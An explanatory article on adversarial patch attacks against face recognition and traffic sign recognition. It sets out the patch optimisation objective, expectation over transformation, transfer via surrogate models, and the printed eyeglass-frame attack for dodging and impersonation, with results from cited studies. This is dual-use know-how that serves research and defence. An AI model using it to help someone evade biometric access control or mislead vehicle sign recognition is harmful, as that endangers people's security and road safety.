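# Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Recognition and Traffic Sign Classification

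## What an adversarial patch is and what it attacks

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of a scene, computed to make an image-recognition model give a wrong output. It can be a sticker on a stop sign, a pair of printed eyeglass frames or a picture on a phone screen held near the mouth. Face recognition and traffic sign recognition are two of its main targets. Face recognition unlocks phones, opens office doors and compares travellers with their passport photos. Traffic sign recognition reads road signs and shows, for example, the speed limit on a car's dashboard. The attacker needs no access to the computer because the patch changes only what is in front of the camera.

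The model under attack is one part of a larger system. A phone may also check that a live person is facing it, and a car's camera may capture a sign in dozens of frames before the car shows anything to the driver. Researchers often test a patch against the model alone, so a high success rate in a paper does not show that the patch would work against the full system in real use.

### Faint changes and patches

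A patch is one kind of adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses that term for an input that resembles an original sample but alters the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. The best-known kind is a faint change spread over all the pixels of an image. The attacker takes an image x and adds a perturbation δ, which holds a small number for each pixel:

x' = x + δ

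A limit ε keeps every entry of δ close to zero. If ε is 8 on a scale of 256 brightness levels, for example, a person will hardly see a difference between x and x', but the model's answer may change completely.

This works when the attacker can give the model a digital file. It is hard to carry over to physical objects because it depends on precise control of the input, as *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out. Printers and cameras lose such small differences. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds that the perturbation covers the whole image, so an attacker who can alter only his own face cannot apply the part that falls on the background.

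A patch gives up faintness in exchange for strength. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the image outright and let the pixels inside that part take any value. The formula for a patched image is

x' = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, and M is the mask, a grid the same size as the image with a 1 at every pixel under the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the formula gives the original pixel where M is 0 and the pattern's pixel where M is 1. The mask therefore sets the patch's position and shape (a strip across the forehead, two bars on a road sign), and p sets the colours inside it.

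A face image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 pixels. A rectangular patch of 60 by 20 pixels covers 1,200 of them, a little under 10%. The attacker can set those 1,200 pixels to any values but must leave the other 11,344 unchanged. With a faint perturbation, the attacker could change all 12,544 pixels, but each by only a few intensity levels.

Unlike a piece of paper that merely covers something, an adversarial patch has a pattern chosen by an algorithm, which usually adjusts p in many small steps to bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants. The formula is an idealisation. The printer shifts the colours, the paper bends, and the camera captures the patch at changing sizes and angles, so the pattern that reaches the model never exactly matches the attacker's digital version.

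Brown and colleagues argue that a patch's visibility is often not a serious drawback, because many systems run without a human checking each input, and a bystander may take the patch for art. Their argument is more convincing for an unattended door than for a staffed border desk.

### From a camera image to an identity

A face recognition system works in stages, as Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. A detector first finds the face in the image and puts a box around it. Alignment then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the face to bring them into standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a common face model, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

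Next, a neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. In ArcFace, a widely used model (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the network receives a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, aligned by five facial points, and returns 512 numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of face recognition, describes how a system of this type reduces about two million pixel values from a surveillance scene to a 12,544-pixel face, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score.

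That score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the lengths of the two lists, so only their directions count. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, training adjusts the network so that two photos of the same person score higher and photos of different people score lower. Because the network learns a general representation, it can also compare people who were not in the training data.

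The system declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. A higher threshold makes it easier to avoid recognition and harder to pass for someone else. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a surveillance system, sets the threshold at 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for monitoring crowds and finding missing people, sets it at 0.72, although both use ArcFace embeddings. A patch that fools a model in one installation may therefore fail in another that runs the same model. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, reports the best threshold for each of 15 models on a standard set of photos. The thresholds are squared distances between embeddings of length one, and each distance d equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine. FaceNet's 1.159 therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.42 and ArcFace's 1.432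 to about 0.28. Across the 15 models, the thresholds range from about 0.16 to 0.46 in cosine terms.

Systems use these scores for two tasks. Verification compares one pair of images and determines whether they match, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Identification compares one image with a gallery of enrolled people and, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, ranks the gallery by similarity. If an identification system also uses a threshold, it can report that nobody matches.

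Some experiments attack a simpler design, a classifier over a fixed list of people. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018) covers both designs. The paper's own models returned a probability for each listed person, whereas the real-world systems it tested later took two photos and returned a similarity score. The difference affects what an attack result means. A classifier's probabilities add up to one, so raising the victim's probability leaves less for everyone else, including the attacker. Similarity scores between embeddings have no fixed total, so an image can match two people at once.

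Authentication systems often add presentation attack detection, also called liveness detection or anti-spoofing, which checks that the camera is seeing a live, undisguised face rather than, for example, a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask. This check runs alongside the recognition model and examines the same face, sometimes with extra sensors. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes checks that use ordinary colour, depth and infrared images, and shows that flat patches leave telltale signs in the depth and infrared images. An impersonator has to get past both the recognition model and this check. The check is less of an obstacle to someone who only wants to avoid recognition, because a rejection doesn't identify them, though it may draw a guard's attention.

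### Dodging and impersonation in numbers

Attacks on face recognition aim for either dodging, where the system fails to recognise the person wearing the patch, or impersonation, where it identifies the wearer as a specific other person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4. Without a patch, the attacker scores 0.70 against his own record and 0.05 against the victim's, so the system recognises him and turns him away if he claims to be the victim. He has to lower the first score by at least 0.30 to dodge recognition, or raise the second by more than 0.35 to impersonate the victim.

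The two tasks look even more similar when the cosines are converted to angles. A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to about 46 degrees, 0.4 to about 66 and 0.05 to about 87, so either attack has to turn the embedding by at least about 21 degrees. Yet Yang and colleagues, in *RobFR*, describe impersonation as generally harder. This may be because many directions in a 512-dimensional space lead away from the attacker's own record, while an impersonator has to move towards one particular point.

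The goals are also separate, as a few invented patches show:

| Image of the attacker | Score against his own record | Score against the victim's record | Result at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.70 | 0.05 | Recognised as himself |
| Patch A | 0.35 | 0.10 | Dodging only |
| Patch B | 0.50 | 0.45 | Impersonation only; he matches both records |
| Patch C | 0.30 | 0.45 | Dodging and impersonation |

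Results like Patch B's also occur in experiments. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that most images that succeeded at impersonation failed at dodging when tested on models other than the one used to make them. Their images carried faint perturbations rather than patches, but the same comparison of two scores with one threshold applies to both.

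Whether this matters depends on the task. If a phone holds only the victim's record, patch B unlocks it as well as patch C does, because the phone never computes the score of 0.50. If a gallery holds both records, the attacker's own record scores highest with patch B, and a system that reports only the best match will identify him. In identification, the attacker can also dodge while his score against his own record stays above the threshold, provided that a stranger's record scores higher.

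### From a road scene to the dashboard

The simplest sign-reading model is a classifier that takes an image cropped to one sign and assigns it a class from a fixed list. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) notes that a small symbol at the centre, such as the digits of a speed limit, determines the class. A patch therefore has little visual evidence to outweigh, and even a blank sticker can cover the symbol. Because every input is a sign and the classifier must assign it a class, the natural goal is a misclassification attack, which makes the system read one sign as another.

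Images from a moving car aren't cropped around the signs, so a detector has to search the whole frame, draw a box around each sign and label it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) divides the detectors in this field into fast one-stage designs such as YOLO and two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN, which have a reputation for accuracy. The usual datasets for classifiers include GTSRB, a German collection of cropped signs. Those for detectors include COCO, a general photo collection that includes stop signs, and ARTS, which Wang and colleagues used for speed limit signs.

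Unlike a classifier, a detector can be made to miss a real sign (a hiding attack) or report a sign that is not there (an appearing attack). NIST considers detectors harder to evade than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes of different sizes. The movement of the car makes the attack harder still, because the patch has to keep working as the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame.

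The detector's output then goes to another function, which in many cars is a display for the driver. Some cars, such as Tesla's, can also react to signs automatically. Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. What the display shows can differ from what the detector finds in a given frame. In the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared only as the car passed the sign. Three of them also used spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has driven past its position.

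### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, and can calculate how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the output. According to NIST, the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. Few real attackers have this knowledge, since companies rarely publish the models in their products. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of the network but not its parameters.

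A black-box attacker can still send images to the model and learn from its outputs. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a forehead patch this way, using only the similarity scores from roughly 10,000 queries to ArcFace. Commercial services slow this down by limiting queries. According to the paper, the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 transactions a minute, so 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours. A phone lock is even less useful to an attacker because it shows only whether the phone unlocked.

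The alternative is to compute the patch on a surrogate model that the attacker has and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Patches transfer often enough to be useful, and NIST cites research that traces this to overlaps in the decision boundaries that different models learn. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) used three surrogates at once to attack a commercial face recognition camera, because the camera exposed no gradients and strictly limited the number of queries. Wang and colleagues also relied on transfer in their tests of cars, whose software is closed.

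Many attacks weaken when transferred to a different model. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attack tends to stop just across the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie somewhere else. Readers can miss this weakening when "black-box" also describes results on models the attacker has queried. Kaznacheev and colleagues use the term for their results on both ArcFace and FaceNet, but only the FaceNet results measure transfer, because they had queried ArcFace thousands of times, while FaceNet played no part in making the patch.

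### Counting success

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts:

ASR = N(success) / N

Papers differ in what they count as an attempt. Yang and colleagues, in *RobFR*, count pairs of images. Brown and colleagues count single images, 400 for each patch size. Kaznacheev and colleagues count image pairs in their digital tests but video frames in their tests with ten volunteers. Leonenkova and colleagues count each trial with a person in front of a camera. Wang and colleagues count each drive past a sign, with three drives for each combination of car, sign and patch, so a rate of 100% for one combination means three out of three.

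An attack's success rate per frame can be a badly misleading measure of whether it fools the car. Wang and colleagues consider a patch that works in half of the frames as a car approaches. If the car remembers every sign it detects, a hiding attack with this 50% success rate fails completely, because the car detects the sign in the other half of the frames. An appearing attack with the same rate succeeds completely, because a single false detection is enough.

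Test conditions matter as much as the unit. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances and gave each photo to four networks, for 16 cases. Without the defence under study, the networks misread the sign in 10 of them, an attack success rate of 62.5%. But the longest distance was 4.58 metres, whereas Wang and colleagues started their drives about 50 metres from the sign.

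A success rate also needs a control, because any object on a face or a sign hides part of it. When Kaznacheev and colleagues put an unoptimised rectangle on the forehead in photos from a standard collection, the score fell below the threshold in 2.3% of pairs with ArcFace, 15.9% with FaceNet and 29.4% with SphereFace. If an attack on SphereFace succeeded in 30% of pairs, almost none of that success would be due to the patch's pattern.

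## How a patch is optimised, shown on the universal patch of 2017

In 2017 Brown and colleagues published a round sticker that makes image classifiers report a toaster almost wherever it appears in the picture. The first adversarial eyeglass frames had appeared a year earlier, but each pair worked for one wearer seen from a fixed angle, whereas the toaster patch is meant for any scene. Its algorithm is simple enough to explain in full, and most later attacks on faces and signs are variations on it. Some add terms for smooth and printable colours, some replace the gradient with a search, and some optimise inside a generative model.

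### The objective

The targets were classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 object classes. Brown and colleagues looked for the patch that gives "toaster" the highest log-probability on average:

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

A(p, x, l, t) is the patched image, made by applying a transformation t (a rotation and a change of size) to the patch p and pasting the result into the image x at location l. This is the mask formula from the previous section, except that the mask now moves, rotates and changes size with the pattern. The expectation E is the average over training images, random locations and random transformations.

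Averaging over images makes the patch work against backgrounds the attacker has never seen. Averaging over locations and transformations means nobody has to place it precisely or photograph it from a set distance. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) instead optimised a square of 42 by 42 pixels for one image and one position, and moving it by a single pixel brought back the original class with high confidence.

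Because the objective sums the logarithms of the toaster's probability across placements, the optimisation gains most by improving placements where the patch still fails. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 in one placement adds 2.3 to the sum, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 in another adds only 0.1.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced averaging over transformations and named it expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, so Athalye and colleagues included those changes in the optimisation. For flat images, they varied the size from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original and the angle by up to 22.5 degrees either way, along with position, brightness and noise. They tested each of 1,000 adversarial images under 1,000 new transformations. On average,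 the classifier reported the attacker's chosen class in 96.4% of these tests.

They also printed two solid objects, after adding stronger lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to the list of transformations. The classifier labelled a printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photos. The adversarial changes covered the whole surface of each object, so these are not results for patches, but they show that a rough model of printing and photography can be good enough for a physical attack.

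Athalye and colleagues state that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range of transformations, and that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. A patch can already take any colour, so its designer will probably have to make it larger to cover a wider range.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) still applies the same pasting formula and average over images to CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. It also optimises the mask, with a penalty that keeps the patch small.

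### One round of the loop

Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, because there are far too many combinations of image, position and angle. The algorithm estimates it from a few random draws at a time. In the code that Brown and colleagues released, the patch starts as a uniform grey and then goes through several hundred rounds like this one:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. For each image, draw a random size, angle and position, and paste the patch in. The patch's diameter ranges from 10% to 100% of the image's width, and the angle goes up to 22.5 degrees either way.
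3. Run the patched images through the classifier and compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of "toaster" averaged over the batch.
4. Follow the gradient from the loss back to the patch. The gradient gives, for every pixel of the patch, the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The classifier's own weights stay fixed. Pasting, turning and resizing only multiply and add pixel values, so the calculation can pass back through them.
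5. Move every pixel a step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Clip the result to valid colours, so that any value darker than black or brighter than full intensity returns to the limit.

Karmon and colleagues clip the patch after each step, as in this list, while Brown's code clips the patched image just before it enters the classifier. Clipping makes the attack succeed less often. Karmon and colleagues tested patches covering 2% of the image, for 14 target classes on 100 images each. The target became the top class in 89% of the trials when the patch could take values that no screen or printer could reproduce, and in 74.1% when it was limited to valid colours.

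In one logged run against the network ResNet-50, the loss starts at 15.8, which corresponds to a toaster probability of about one in eight million. It falls to 2.5 after 300 rounds, rises to 5.6 after 350, and is 3.3 after 450. Such jumps are expected because each round draws new sizes and positions for the patch, which at its smallest covers less than 1% of the image. Running 1,000 rounds against five networks together took only 63 minutes.

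### A worked example

A two-pixel patch is enough to show why the average matters. Suppose each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, and the patch can land in three positions. In each position, the model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The attack succeeds if the score is positive.

| Position | Weights | Score of patch (1, 0) | Score of patch (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
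| First | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |
| Second | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| Third | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Average | (1.33, 0.67) | 1.33 | 2 |

An attacker who considers only the first position will choose (1, 0), because the first pixel raises the score there and the second lowers it. That patch scores 3 in the first position but fails in the second, where it scores −1. The weights averaged over the three positions are both positive, so the best patch on average has both pixels at full brightness. It scores one point lower than (1, 0) in the first position but works in all three.

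The loop reaches the same patch without computing the average. The patch starts at (0.5, 0.5), and each step adds 0.3 times the weights of the position drawn. If the second position is drawn first, the patch moves to (0.2, 1.1), which clips to (0.2, 1). The first position then moves it to (1.1, 0.7), which clips to (1, 0.7), and the third moves it to (1.6, 1), which clips to (1, 1). Further draws will keep moving the patch away from (1, 1) and back, much like the jumps in the ResNet-50 log. In a real network the weights are not constant, so the algorithm has to compute a new gradient in every round.

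The patch with the best average score can still fail at some positions. If the second position had the weights (−1, 0.5), both averaged weights would still be positive and (1, 1) would still be the best patch on average, but it would score −0.5 at that position and fail.

### Results by size and setting

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the white-box tests, they optimised a patch on one network, or on all five together, and tested it on the same network or networks. In the transfer test, they optimised it on four and tested it on the fifth. The control was a picture of a real toaster. For each size, they pasted the patch or the control picture into the test images at random places and counted how often the top prediction was "toaster".

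The paper shows its results as curves. Karmon and colleagues put the white-box success rate at about 90% for a patch covering about 10% of the image. Transfer to other networks was harder. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) notes that a patch optimised on four networks did not fool the fifth at a high rate when it covered less than 10% of the image. Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches by forcing the pattern to stay close to a tie-dye design with a peace sign. Karmon and colleagues estimate that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to match the plain one at 10%.

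These areas are large for a road scene, where a sign usually fills less than 10% of the frame when a car first has to recognise it.

The released code includes a demonstration with 16 images per test, in which the patch or comparison picture covers about 20% of the image. The white-box patch succeeded on 15 images against Xception, the transferred patch on 14 against VGG19, and the picture of a real toaster on 1 against Inception v3. The transfer figure overstates how well the patch transfers, because VGG19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG16, one of the four networks used to make the patch.

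Brown and colleagues printed the sticker on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 classified a photo of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box test, since VGG16 was one of the networks used to optimise the sticker, and the paper gives no success rate over many photos. On Demitasse, a phone app by another developer, the sticker worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not optimised the colours for printing. The app also used an unknown model, so the test does not show how much of the loss came from printing and how much from transfer to another model.

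### Why a small region can outweigh the rest of the image

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how people label training photos. A photo may show several objects but has only one label, so the network must learn to pick out the most salient one, and an optimised pattern can be more salient than any real object. They also predicted that an object detector, which labels each object separately, would label a toaster patch as a toaster without changing how it labels the rest of the scene.

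Later work on detectors contradicts that prediction, so single-label training cannot be the whole explanation. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) suggests that one well-crafted sign on the pavement could suppress the detection of pedestrians, cars and street signs that it does not touch. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) describes a way this can happen in DETR, a transformer-based detector. A transformer splits the image into parts and computes two lists of numbers for each part, a query and a key. It then compares each part's query with every part's key. The closer one part's query matches another's key, the more the first part attends to the second. The patch shifts one key towards the cluster of queries, so all of them attend to one place and the detector misses the remaining objects.

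Karmon and colleagues tested the saliency idea directly on classifiers. They took 2,800 patched images, changed the pixels step by step along the gradient, either towards the original class or away from the target class, and looked for the 42 by 42 pixel window with the largest changes. If the gradients traced the classification to the patch, that window should usually have overlapped it. It did in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the measure.

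This is good evidence that gradient maps will not reliably reveal a patch. It is weaker evidence that the patch doesn't dominate the classification, because a gradient measures how a small further change would affect the output. A patch that already pushes the output close to its limit may have a small gradient and still be the main reason for the classification.

The pattern adds information to the image as well as hiding part of it. Many of the patches that Karmon and colleagues computed resembled miniature versions of the target class, with its fur or eyes. In *PatchAttack*, Yang and colleagues found that single-colour patches performed poorly when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, since they remove information without adding any. Patches with textures learned from the target class succeeded in more than 99% of attacks while covering about 10% of the image on average.

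*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) traces the vulnerability of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 to two design features. These networks compute a grid of local features, each from its own region of the image, and average them to choose a class. The first weakness is the size of the regions. In ResNet-50 each region measures 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual input image, so a patch almost anywhere can affect most of the features, though its influence is weaker far from a region's centre. The second weakness is the averaging, because a few very large values can outweigh many ordinary ones. For example, if 44 of 49 local features each contribute 5 points to "banana" and the other five each contribute 60 to "toaster", then "toaster" wins by 300 to 220.

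Their measurements fit this account. On 5,000 ImageNet photos, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of local features that pointed to a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the photos. The result on ImageNette, a subset with ten classes, is stronger evidence. Under attack, 43.6% of the local features still pointed to the right class, but the final answer was wrong for 99.1% of the images. A few extreme values can explain this gap, which a count of one vote per feature cannot, and Xiang and colleagues did find unusually large values for the wrong class.

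*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect for universal patches, which usually produce very long feature vectors. Capping the length of these vectors made several networks more robust to white-box patches while keeping satisfactory accuracy on ordinary images. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because removing the suspected cause weakened the attack.

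Faint perturbations can also work on many different images, as the toaster patch does. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared a network's raw outputs for images and for such perturbations and concluded that the perturbation supplies the dominant features, while the image behaves like noise. A fixed pattern can therefore dominate an image without being visible or confined to one region.

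### Optimising on several models at once

An attacker who cannot see inside the target can extend the average to cover models as well as positions. The objective becomes

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ Σₘ log Prₘ(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where m runs over the surrogate models. In each round the algorithm computes the loss on every surrogate and adds up the gradients.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the benefit of using several surrogates for changes spread over the whole image, with 100 photos and five networks. When they used one surrogate, another network classified only 0% to 4% of the images as the attacker's chosen class. With four surrogates, the fifth network did so for 11% to 46%. Causing any error was far easier. Another network misclassified 61% to 95% of the images made with one surrogate, and at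 least 94% of those made with four. The researchers also sent 100 images made with one surrogate and 100 made with four to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose model they did not know. It returned labels close to the chosen class for 2 of the images made with one surrogate and 18 of those made with four.

Their measurements also suggest why this works. The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, so a step that helps against one network does little against the next. But the boundaries around the correct class lay in similar places, so the networks share weaknesses even though each one's gradient mostly reflects its own peculiarities.

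An example with invented numbers shows what averaging does in such a case. Suppose each gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a model-specific part of length 5, with all these parts at right angles to each other. Two such gradients have a cosine of 1/26, or about 0.04, so they look almost unrelated. Averaging four of them keeps the shared part at length 1 but reduces the combined model-specific part to 5/√4 = 2.5. The shared weakness then counts for twice as much in each step, relative to the model-specific part. Doubling it again would take sixteen surrogates.

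The benefit depends on the target having the same weakness, and for patches the drop can be steep. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, optimised ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, on three networks at once. They then pasted each patch into 5,000 photos at random angles and positions and counted the images that each network assigned to the attacker's class:

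| Networks tested | Part in making the patches | Images assigned to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet | Surrogates | 25.6%, 43.1%, 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet, MobileNet, Inception v3 | None | 9.0%, 1.7%, 10.6% |
| Three ResNet-50 networks hardened by training on adversarial examples | None | 0.3% to 0.5% |

Even when the patches didn't produce the target class, they still caused errors. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 41.2%, though part of that loss comes from covering 5% of the picture. Such errors may be enough for dodging or hiding attacks. Impersonation, or making a classifier read a stop sign as a particular speed limit, requires a specific output, and the patches' ability to force one transferred poorly.

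Transfer depends on which surrogates are used as well as how many. *IAP* (2025), a study of less conspicuous patches, found that it depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are in design and on their relative size. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tested changes to the whole image, computed on four convolutional networks together. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against those four networks, but on 32% against ViT, a transformer, and on between 53% and 68% against three other networks with transformer designs.

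## Printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition

The toaster patch works in any scene, but an attacker in front of a face recognition camera only needs a pattern that works on his own face and that he can wear without drawing attention. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) put the pattern on eyeglass frames, because many people wear glasses and an inkjet printer can print the front of a frame for about 22 cents.

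### Why the pattern goes on the frames

The researchers first attacked digital photos, changing any part of the face, to fool a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. For each goal, dodging and impersonation, they used three photos of each of 20 celebrities, and every attempt succeeded. Pixels on the face changed by an average of only 1.7 colour levels out of 256.

An attacker cannot physically wear such small changes to the pixels of their face. When the researchers printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the pixels differed from the original by an average of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the change the attack depends on. Even a perfect printer would not help much, because the attacker would still have to recolour their own skin pixel by pixel.

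Sharif and colleagues therefore used a patch, confining the pattern to the frames and letting the pixels there take any colour. The frames cover about 6.5% of the aligned photo, or some 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels. In digital tests, every dodging attempt succeeded. Impersonation succeeded in 92% of attempts against the celebrity network and in all attempts against two classifiers with shorter lists of people. The researchers suspect the rate was lower for the longer list because other people's regions lie between the attacker and some targets.

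The two shorter lists were used to test real glasses. A classifier will misidentify anyone it was not trained to recognise, with or without the frames, so the researchers retrained the end of the celebrity network to recognise 10 people in one version and 143 in the other. Both lists included the paper's first three authors, who wore the frames.

### The objective, term by term

For impersonation, the pattern on the frames is the solution r̂ of

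r̂ = arg min over r of [ Σₓ L(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r) ]

Here r is the change to the pixels under the frames, x runs over a set of photos of the wearer, f is the classifier and t is the target person. The weights are κ₁ = 0.15 and κ₂ = 0.25. Sharif and colleagues found that these values worked but could not search broadly for better ones. The optimisation loop is much like the one for the toaster patch and runs for up to 300 rounds. In each round the frames shift by up to three pixels and turn by up to four degrees, to allow for glasses that slip on the nose. With about 30 photos, the calculation took around 4.4 hours on a laptop.

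The first term is the classification loss:

L(f(x), t) = −log( exp(fₜ(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) )

where fₖ(x) is the classifier's output for person k. The loss is small when the output for the target is well above the others. Summing over many photos of the wearer does the same job as averaging over scenes did for the toaster patch. For dodging, the attacker instead maximises the loss for his own identity.

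Total variation, the second term, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σᵢⱼ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Each pixel is compared with the one below it and the one to its right. Take two grey patches of two by two pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and leave out comparisons that would cross the patch's edge:

| Patch | Top row | Bottom row | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
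| Smooth | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 | √0.02 + 0.1 + 0.1 ≈ 0.34 |
| Noisy | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | √2 + 1 + 1 ≈ 3.41 |

Both patches have an average brightness of 0.5, but the noisy one has ten times the total variation. At a weight of 0.15, the penalty is about 0.51 for the noisy patch and 0.05 for the other, so the noisy patch has a lower total loss only if its classification loss is lower by more than 0.46. The penalty is used because cameras blur sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels and because smooth patterns look more natural, but it can also hinder the search for an effective patch. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) reports that a smoothness term with delayed constraints raised the average success rate of physical attacks by a factor of 1.17 in white-box tests and 1.97 in black-box tests.

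The third term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For a single pixel with colour q it is

NPS(q) = Πₚ |q − p|

where p runs over a set of printable colours. The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. If q equals any printable colour, one factor is zero and so is the product. Suppose a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.5 would then score 0, a pixel of 0.6 would score 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008, and a pure white pixel would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. To find the real set, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photo to 30. They also measured how the printer shifted each colour and corrected for the shift before printing.

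However, because the score is a product of 30 distances, a colour at a distance of 0.5 from all 30 printable colours would score only about one billionth, so the term can noticeably affect only extreme colours. This may be one reason why Komkov and Petiushko (2019) dropped the score from *AdvHat*, an attack that uses a printed sticker on a hat, after finding that it made no difference.

### Three wearers in one room

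Each of the three authors wore dodging and impersonation frames to test both classifiers. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photos per session. The percentages below are shares of those photos.

| People on the list | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
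|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First author | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 10 | Second author | 97% | First author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 143 | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |

In the fifth column, an impersonation counts if the target gets the highest probability, however low that is. The last column also requires the probability to exceed a threshold, 0.85 for the short list and 0.90 for the long one. With these thresholds, the classifiers still accepted about 92% of genuine photos, but four of the six pairs succeeded less often. Sharif and colleagues suggest that success in one photo out of six may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. But both pairs with that rate failed in every photo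 once the threshold applied, so repeated attempts would probably help only where the operator has set a low threshold or none.

The frames covered about 6% of the image, except for a pair covering 10% that the first author needed to dodge recognition by the 10-person classifier. With the standard frames, he did not dodge recognition in any photo. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photos, and the researchers think the classifier had come to associate glasses with him. If so, that association may have helped the second author, whose randomly chosen target for impersonation was the first author.

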